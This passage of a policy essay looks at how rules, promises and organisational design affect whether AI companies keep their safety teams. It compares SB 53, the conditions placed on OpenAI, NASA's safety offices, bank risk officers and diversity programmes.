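SB 53 also bars retaliation against employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents if they report certain dangers. But it might not stop a company from closing the whole team and saying it did so to save money, unless the employees could prove that the real reason was something they had reported.

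#### The conditions on OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI's for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. A nonprofit foundation controls it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object to the change, on certain conditions.

The conditions protect a committee of directors. OpenAI's nonprofit keeps a Safety and Security Committee that can demand safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems" (Delaware News, 2025), even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) adds a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, initially the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, may not sit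 on the company's board.

OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's charitable mission when they deal with safety and security, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the restructuring. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that the attorneys general also reserved the right to go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions. That right gives the conditions more force than a promise on a company's website.

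The committee's independence depends on its members. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign, pointed out that the nonprofit and company boards were identical at the time except for Kolter. The nonprofit can dismiss the company's directors, but its directors would have had to dismiss themselves. The settlement partly addressed this by requiring the nonprofit to have at least two directors who are not on the company's board within a year, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*.

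OpenAI scattered or reorganised its Preparedness team nine months after accepting the conditions. The conditions quoted here did not require the company to keep that team or any minimum number of safety staff. OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, but a reorganisation below board level probably does not count. The committee could have objected if it thought the change weakened the company's safety processes, but it is unclear whether it considered the matter.

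A board committee can stop a dangerous release only if somebody tells it about the danger. Its members are part-time directors who cannot run the tests, so they depend on staff whose budgets and careers the company's executives control. Those staff may also have lost their team.

### A duty to do the work or a duty to keep the team

Laws and official conditions can require a company to carry out a task or maintain a unit. Almost all the AI rules concern tasks.

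| Rule | What the company must do | Could it close a safety team and still comply? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | assess and reduce risks, and give suitable resources to the people responsible | yes, if other staff take over with enough resources |
| SB 53 | publish a framework and follow it | yes, after revising any text that names the team |
| Conditions on OpenAI | keep a board committee that can stop releases | yes |
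| Deferred prosecution agreement | keep up a compliance programme for the agreement's term | risky if the agreement describes the office |

No regulator appears to have penalised an AI developer for shrinking or closing a safety team. Under these rules, a regulator would probably have no grounds to do so unless some of the work had stopped.

Requiring a company to do a task, rather than to keep a team, has advantages. If Preparedness was absorbed but its specialists still test every model with the same access, the law has achieved its purpose without the team. Governments are also poorly placed to decide how a company should arrange its departments, and a rule that fixed one arrangement might keep a team in place after the danger it was set up for had changed.

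The Sentencing Commission wanted companies to put a specific senior person in charge. In the ethics surveys, 54 per cent of companies had named one, but most of those people had little time for the job. An AI law that required a "head of catastrophic risk" could easily lead to the same result.

European data protection law imposes a stronger kind of duty. Since 2018, organisations that handle personal data in certain risky ways have had to appoint a data protection officer. They must give the officer the necessary resources and a direct line to top management, and may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code gives the head of a safety team comparable protection. Such a rule would matter most when a founding leader leaves, because the company would have to appoint a successor.

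Even that rule would leave most of the team exposed. A protected officer with no staff can write a warning, but someone still has to find the problem. A rule that required the testing itself and made a named person responsible for it would cover more. The company would have to test each model, have that person sign the result, and show what staff and compute that person had.

### What a broken promise costs

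Most of what AI companies say about their safety teams is voluntary. A promise restrains a company only if breaking it would cost more than keeping it. Let K be the yearly cost of keeping the promise, p the chance that outsiders discover a breach, and L the loss to the company if they do. Breaking the promise pays when:

K > p × L

Suppose a company has promised a safety team computing power that would earn $200 million a year from customers. If the company withholds it, outsiders have a 20 per cent chance of finding out, which would cost the company $500 million in lost staff, customers and goodwill. The expected loss is $100 million, so the company gains by breaking the promise. If it had to publish the team's compute every quarter and the chance of discovery rose to 90 per cent, the expected loss would be $450 million and keeping the promise would be cheaper.

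Only large fines add much to a company's expected loss. A $1 million penalty makes almost no difference. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, a 3 per cent fine would be $900 million, which adds $180 million to that loss even with a 20 per cent chance of discovery. But a regulator could impose such a fine only for breaking a legal duty, and a company can break its promise to a team without breaking the law.

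Companies seem to have lost little by breaking promises about safety teams. OpenAI kept growing very fast after the bad publicity over the compute it had promised Superalignment. Meta faced no visible penalty for splitting up its Responsible AI team soon after telling the UK summit that it was still investing in the team.

Employees are probably the most effective enforcers of a company's promises to its safety team, because they can see whether the promised chips arrived and can move to a rival. But their main sanction is to leave, and each resignation weakens the team the promise was meant to protect. Investors may become another check as AI companies list their shares, because shareholders can sue if a promise in a listing document misleads them. For that reason, lawyers will usually try to make the wording vague.

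It may also matter who makes the promise. In a laboratory experiment summarised in Journal of Accountancy, 124 students played managers and investors in an investment game. A code of ethics made managers less opportunistic and investors more confident only when the managers publicly signed a statement that they would follow it. A classroom game lasts minutes and a chief executive has much more at stake, so the experiment can't show how large the effect would be in a company. But the result suggests asking for a commitment signed by the executive who allocates the chips, rather than one from the company as a whole.

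Demanding more promises can backfire. Desai (2026), in *Decoupling in a Different Way*, argues that an organisation whose practices are visible to outsiders may adopt a practice without a written policy, so it can drop the practice later. In Desai's test on American police agencies, those that did more community policing were more likely to have a formal policy for it, but the link was weaker for agencies facing many conflicting demands. Powerful outside groups did not seem able to push agencies into writing policies.

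AI companies face many conflicting demands too, so the lack of a written commitment to a safety team is only weak evidence that the team is weak. SB 53 might give companies more reason to promise little in writing, because it makes developers liable for failing to follow their own frameworks. The EU code limits this by setting minimum contents for signatories' frameworks, including who is responsible for each risk.

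A useful promise would therefore be narrow enough for an outsider to check. No court or journalist could prove that a company had broken the promise "We remain committed to safety." A company could instead promise that its safety team will receive at least 5 per cent of research compute each quarter until the end of 2028, that an outside auditor will publish the figure within a month, and that the chief executive will explain any shortfall in writing. The company could still break this promise, but the public would know within about four months.

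## Is a team safer as a separate unit or inside research and product groups?

Most of the new AI rules let a company decide where its safety staff work. Some companies embed them in the groups that build and sell models. Others keep them in a separate unit with its own head and budget and direct access to senior executives. In a third design, a small central office places most of its staff in other groups. The choice affects how easily an executive can close the team and whether anyone still does the work afterwards.

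### The case for embedding

Red teaming, deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, often starts too late to change much. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did this work or were closely involved in it. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. Managers may not want to hear about a serious finding that late. On the fifth day of one test, a red teamer's boss hinted that the defending side ought to win because that would save trouble later. Another team found that they could pause the sensors feeding an AI weather forecast. Their leaders were furious and eventually ordered them to stop the attacks.

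Embedded staff can find such flaws while they are still easy to fix, because they see the model during development and know which engineer can change it. Mark Chen gave much the same reason when he put OpenAI's safety teams under its research leadership in July 2026. Embedding may also protect jobs, because a manager looking for savings can easily spot a separate unit with no revenue but sees an engineer who tests models inside a research group as part of the cost of building them. This argument is plausible but not established, and in Hill and Birkinshaw's data on venture units, contact with other business units did not by itself predict survival.

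Working closely with developers can also make testers worse at their job. A university researcher told Ren and colleagues that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines. Embedded staff may also take on their group's priorities. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second-least compliant firm on AI safety, because regulators would go after the least compliant and too much caution would annoy customers.

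The interviews are better evidence for early testing than for embedding, because a separate team could also test throughout development if the company gave it each model early. Formal separation also didn't protect the two red teamers whose superiors wanted the defenders to win. Both worked for outsourcing firms that tested other companies' systems, and an outside firm still depends on whoever pays for the test.

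### The case for a separate unit

A separate unit can object without asking permission from the people it is checking, but only if it has its own funding. NASA's safety offices went without independent funding for decades. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which examined the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and its seven astronauts, traced the problem back to the early 1960s, when the human spaceflight programme paid for NASA's reliability office. By 1963 that office had disappeared from the organisation charts. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress made NASA set up separate safety offices, but their funding was still tied to the programmes they oversaw.

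After the shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA set up a safety office independent of its programmes, with direct authority across the agency. NASA opened a headquarters office that July, but its head did not get direct authority, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on the programmes for money. Government auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, but NASA kept it, and the board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia found the same fault in 2003. The headquarters office had survived for 17 years without the authority the commission recommended.

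When foam struck the space shuttle Columbia during launch, the engineers who assessed the damage had the right expertise but little direct connection to the managers running the mission. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered this the most compelling reason communication about the damage was so poor. A separate safety unit at an AI company could fail in the same way if its staff rarely met the people who decide on product launches.

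The closure of a separate team is also easier for outsiders to notice. An executive who closes a named unit has to tell its members, and the news often reaches the press, whereas a research manager can move one embedded tester to product work without anyone outside noticing. But publicity only protects a team if the company minds the criticism, and it did not stop OpenAI from dissolving its Superalignment team.

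Colleagues may also come to expect objections from a separate unit and stop taking them seriously. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers told one member of a group to play devil's advocate. The assigned critic had little effect when the others knew the disagreement was only a role.

### What became of NASA's independent authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent engineering authority to control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. Warwick, in Flight International, quoted one board member's reason: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." In 2002, a task force had made the more drastic proposal that an independent safety group hold one of three "keys" to each launch, with NASA and its main contractor holding the other two, so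 that the group could stop any flight.

In response to the board, NASA's chief engineer issued warrants that gave senior specialists personal authority over the technical requirements for one system, such as the shuttle's propulsion, or for one engineering discipline. A headquarters fund paid for this work, and the specialists were not allowed to report to a programme manager. On questions of human safety they had as much authority as the programme manager, and disputes went to headquarters.

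After about a year, a new administrator, Michael Griffin, moved the authority into NASA's existing engineering departments. Unusually for an absorption, he kept a separate chain of command. Engineers reported to the administrator through the directors of NASA's field centres, and programme managers could not change the requirements for safe flight. Before a launch, the engineers certified that the requirements were adequate, the programme manager certified that the programme had met them, and the safety office checked that the programme manager had complied. The drawback was that engineers who worked on a project now also set its technical requirements.

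NASA's change also made the system depend less on particular people. A warrant had belonged to a named person rather than to a post, so each departure left a gap until the chief engineer found a successor. Under the later system, whole departments owned the requirements.

It is hard to tell whether either version made flights safer. The shuttle flew 22 more missions without a disaster before NASA retired it in 2011. But NASA had lost two of the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three even if nothing had improved. Outside reviewers of the return to flight, whose observations SpaceRef published, still complained of leadership and management failures, which rearranging the lines of authority had evidently not fixed.

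### The standing of bank risk officers

Banks have a similar conflict between speed and caution, and much better data. Traders can earn bonuses for years from bets that occasionally cause enormous losses, and a risk officer is supposed to restrain them. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank groups, which held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets in 2007. They built a yearly index of each bank's risk management from six facts:

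- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid people
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average.

A bank's tail risk here is the average fall in its share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, which was 4.7 per cent for a typical bank. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk was about 13 per cent lower the following year, which would take a typical bank from 4.7 to about 4.1 per cent. Comparing different banks gave a smaller reduction of about 5 per cent. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and better returns during the financial crisis.

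In 1994, only 40 per cent of the banks in the sample had a chief risk officer. By 2008, the worst year of the crisis, all of them did, so having one no longer distinguished one bank from another. The officers' rank and pay still varied widely, and fewer than half were among their bank's five best-paid executives in 2009. An AI company that appoints a head of safety has done only what all of these banks had done by 2008.

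Cautious banks may both take fewer risks and promote their risk officers, in which case the officers' standing would not itself reduce losses. The banks hit hardest by Russia's 1998 financial crisis still had weaker risk management in later years, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk changes slowly. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes only the effect of attitudes that stay constant. After further tests, Ellul and Yerramilli concluded that changing attitudes could not explain the whole result. They also considered whether banks appointed powerless risk officers merely to satisfy supervisors, but if all banks had done so, the index should not have predicted losses.

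The study did not measure whether risk staff sat with the traders or how long risk departments lasted. It supports giving a head of safety high rank and an active board committee to report to, which a company could do under any of the three designs.

A risk department can also fail without anyone closing it. According to Kroll and colleagues, staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a test that showed how badly rising interest rates would hurt the bank, and the risk department responded by changing its model's assumptions. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. It had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, but the vacancy came after the change in assumptions, so it cannot have caused that change.

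### A central office with staff in other groups

If everyone is responsible for safety, no one may take responsibility for it. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) tested this idea on a different goal, getting more women and black people into management. They combined federal workforce records with a survey of 708 private American workplaces, covering 1971 to 2002, and compared each workplace before and after it adopted a programme. The table gives the change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group.

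| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Written plan with yearly goals | +9% | no clear change | +4% |
| Diversity training for managers | no clear change | −7% | no clear change |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | no clear change | −8% |

The programmes in the first three rows made a person or group responsible for progress, and they worked better than those that tried to change managers one by one. Training also had better results for white women in workplaces where someone was responsible for progress. The absolute gains were modest. In the average workplace that set up a committee, black women's share of management posts rose from 1.4 to 1.8 per cent.

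The committees are the closest match to a central safety office with staff elsewhere, since their members typically came from different departments and managerial levels. They did about as well as full-time staff or better, so responsibility does not seem to require a separate department. But if a workplace set up a committee just as a new boss began promoting more women, the method would count the boss's effect as the committee's. The study also measured the programmes' results, not how long they lasted. Employers reported rarely ending a programme, but the managers surveyed were recalling up to three decades of history and may have forgotten some that ended.

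At an AI company, the central office would write the tests, hire the testers and keep the right to object to a launch, while the testers worked every day in research and product groups. After the Columbia accident, NASA did something similar on a small scale with its Engineering and Safety Center, which drew on specialists from across the country to run independent tests, according to the agency's return-to-flight plan (NASA, 2004).

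How well this design works depends on who controls the testers' pay and promotion. If the research manager does, the testers are effectively ordinary embedded staff. If the central office does, they can risk annoying the research manager, but that manager may then leave them out of early discussions. The office is also small and cheap, so it might survive long after the groups have taken back its testers. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI outlived the Ethics and Society team that had helped employees apply its principles.

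### Losing the team and losing the work

Which design is safer may depend on whether we care about the team or its work. Suppose a company has ten safety staff. If they form a separate unit, there is a 20 per cent chance each year that an executive closes it. If the company instead puts two of them in each of five groups, each group has its own 20 per cent chance each year of moving its pair to other work.

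After three years, the company keeps, on average, about half of the staff under either design (0.8³ is 51 per cent). The separate unit is either intact or gone, with almost equal chances. With embedding, the company will very probably have lost some of the five pairs but not all of them, since the chance that all five have gone is about 3 per cent and the chance that all five are still at work is about 4 per cent.

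Whether a safety team is safer as a separate unit or spread across research and product groups depends on its work. If five product groups each test their own product for bias, three can carry on when the other two stop. A group studying whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon needs several kinds of specialist working together, and if it shrank from ten people to four, it might be unable to run the tests. A separate unit therefore suits work that needs a minimum number of people, even though one decision can close the unit.

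The example also assumes that the five groups decide independently. A race to release products puts pressure on all of them at once, as it did across the industry in 2023. If every group always cut its testers in the same month, embedding would be no safer than a separate unit, and outsiders would be less likely to notice the loss.

### A finding three weeks before a launch

Suppose a company plans to release a model in 21 days. A tester finds that in 6 of 50 attempts the model gives usable help with a dangerous step in growing a pathogen, when it should always refuse. Retraining and retesting the model would take five weeks and delay the launch by at least two weeks. Engineers could add a filter in one week instead, but they would have little time to check whether it worked.

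If the tester is embedded in research, the engineer at the next desk hears about the problem that afternoon and can start retraining the next day. The head of research, who has promised the chief executive a launch date, decides whether to delay the launch. The tester can argue for a delay but cannot impose one, and any appeal goes through the head of research. If the company's most senior safety specialist resigns that month, the tests continue because the tester's own manager has not changed, but the company loses the one senior person who would have asked whether anybody had checked the filter.

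If the tester belongs to a separate unit, the finding first goes to the unit's head. The unit takes three days to reproduce it, and the researchers spend another week arguing that the prompts were unrealistic. Retraining therefore starts ten days late, and the launch would slip by more than three weeks instead of two. But the head can go straight to the chief executive. If the company's rules require the head's signature, the launch waits until the head is satisfied; otherwise, the chief executive decides after hearing both sides. The head's resignation does much more damage in this arrangement, because the report may sit unread, or the company may appoint an acting head from research who signs off.

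With a central office, the tester tells the engineer and the office on the same day. Retraining can begin at once while the office checks the filter, and the head of the office can object to the launch if neither the retrained model nor the filter is ready. If the head resigns, the tester still has the model and the engineer's help. But the only manager left nearby is the head of research, so the tester loses protection when the pressure to launch is greatest.

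Under the last two designs, the result depends on what happens when the post that must approve a launch is empty, and companies can easily forget to write a rule for this. If no launch can go ahead until the post is filled, executives have a strong reason to find a successor quickly. If approval instead passes to the head of research, a resignation removes the check.

### Depending less on one person

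Vacancies at the head of safety teams are common enough to matter. If heads of safety stay for 21 months and the company takes three months to replace each of them, the post would be empty for one month in eight, and about one launch in eight would happen without a head of safety. OpenAI's Preparedness team had no named head for about ten months, long enough for about three of the company's large launches.

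A deputy can take over, but only if the company has already given the deputy the power to sign, object and speak to the board. The deputy also needs to know the executives who decide on launches, which is unlikely if the head handles every important conversation alone. If the deputy stayed in three out of four vacancies, the share of launches with nobody in charge would fall from one in eight to one in 32. But deputies may leave with their leaders, and Superalignment lost both of its leaders within days. If the head of research chooses the permanent successor, they may pick someone who rarely objects. A board committee or the chief executive would have less reason to do so, though a chief executive in a hurry might.

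Written procedures can settle some disputes in advance. Kroll and colleagues argue that permission to raise a concern is of little use unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive. Their example is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large internet services running, where engineers and executives agree on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. A service that should work 99.9 per cent of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Once it has used up that time, the engineers can hold back new features. Executives can usually overrule them, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

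A safety team could agree on a similar limit, such as no launch if the model gives dangerous help in more than 1 of 50 attempts. In the example above, a successor could then point to the 6 failures on their first day without having to win the argument again. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. Internet companies lose money when their services fail, so executives have their own reasons to respect the budget, but an AI company may launch many unsafe models before anything goes wrong.

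| Feature | What it would do when a leader leaves | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy with the power to sign | someone can object the next day | no direct test; OpenAI's Safety Systems twice had an insider ready |
| Written procedures | tests and limits stay in force | a comparison of two organisations, one of them Alcoholics Anonymous |
| Required step in release | each launch creates demand for the work | common in running internet services; no comparison of safety teams |
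| High rank and an active board committee | the next head inherits a hearing | tested at 72 banks, on losses rather than survival |
| Named staff or a committee | someone still owns the task | tested in 708 workplaces, on results rather than survival |
| Budget outside the groups it checks | those groups cannot starve the team | NASA's history, without a comparison group |

None of these studies tracked a unit before and after its head left. Public filings might make that possible for banks. Companies listed in the United States must name their executive officers in these filings, so a researcher could find banks whose chief risk officer left, then check whether the successor had the same rank and relative pay and whether the board's risk committee still met as often. As with safety teams, the most useful cases would be officers who left because of illness or retirement.
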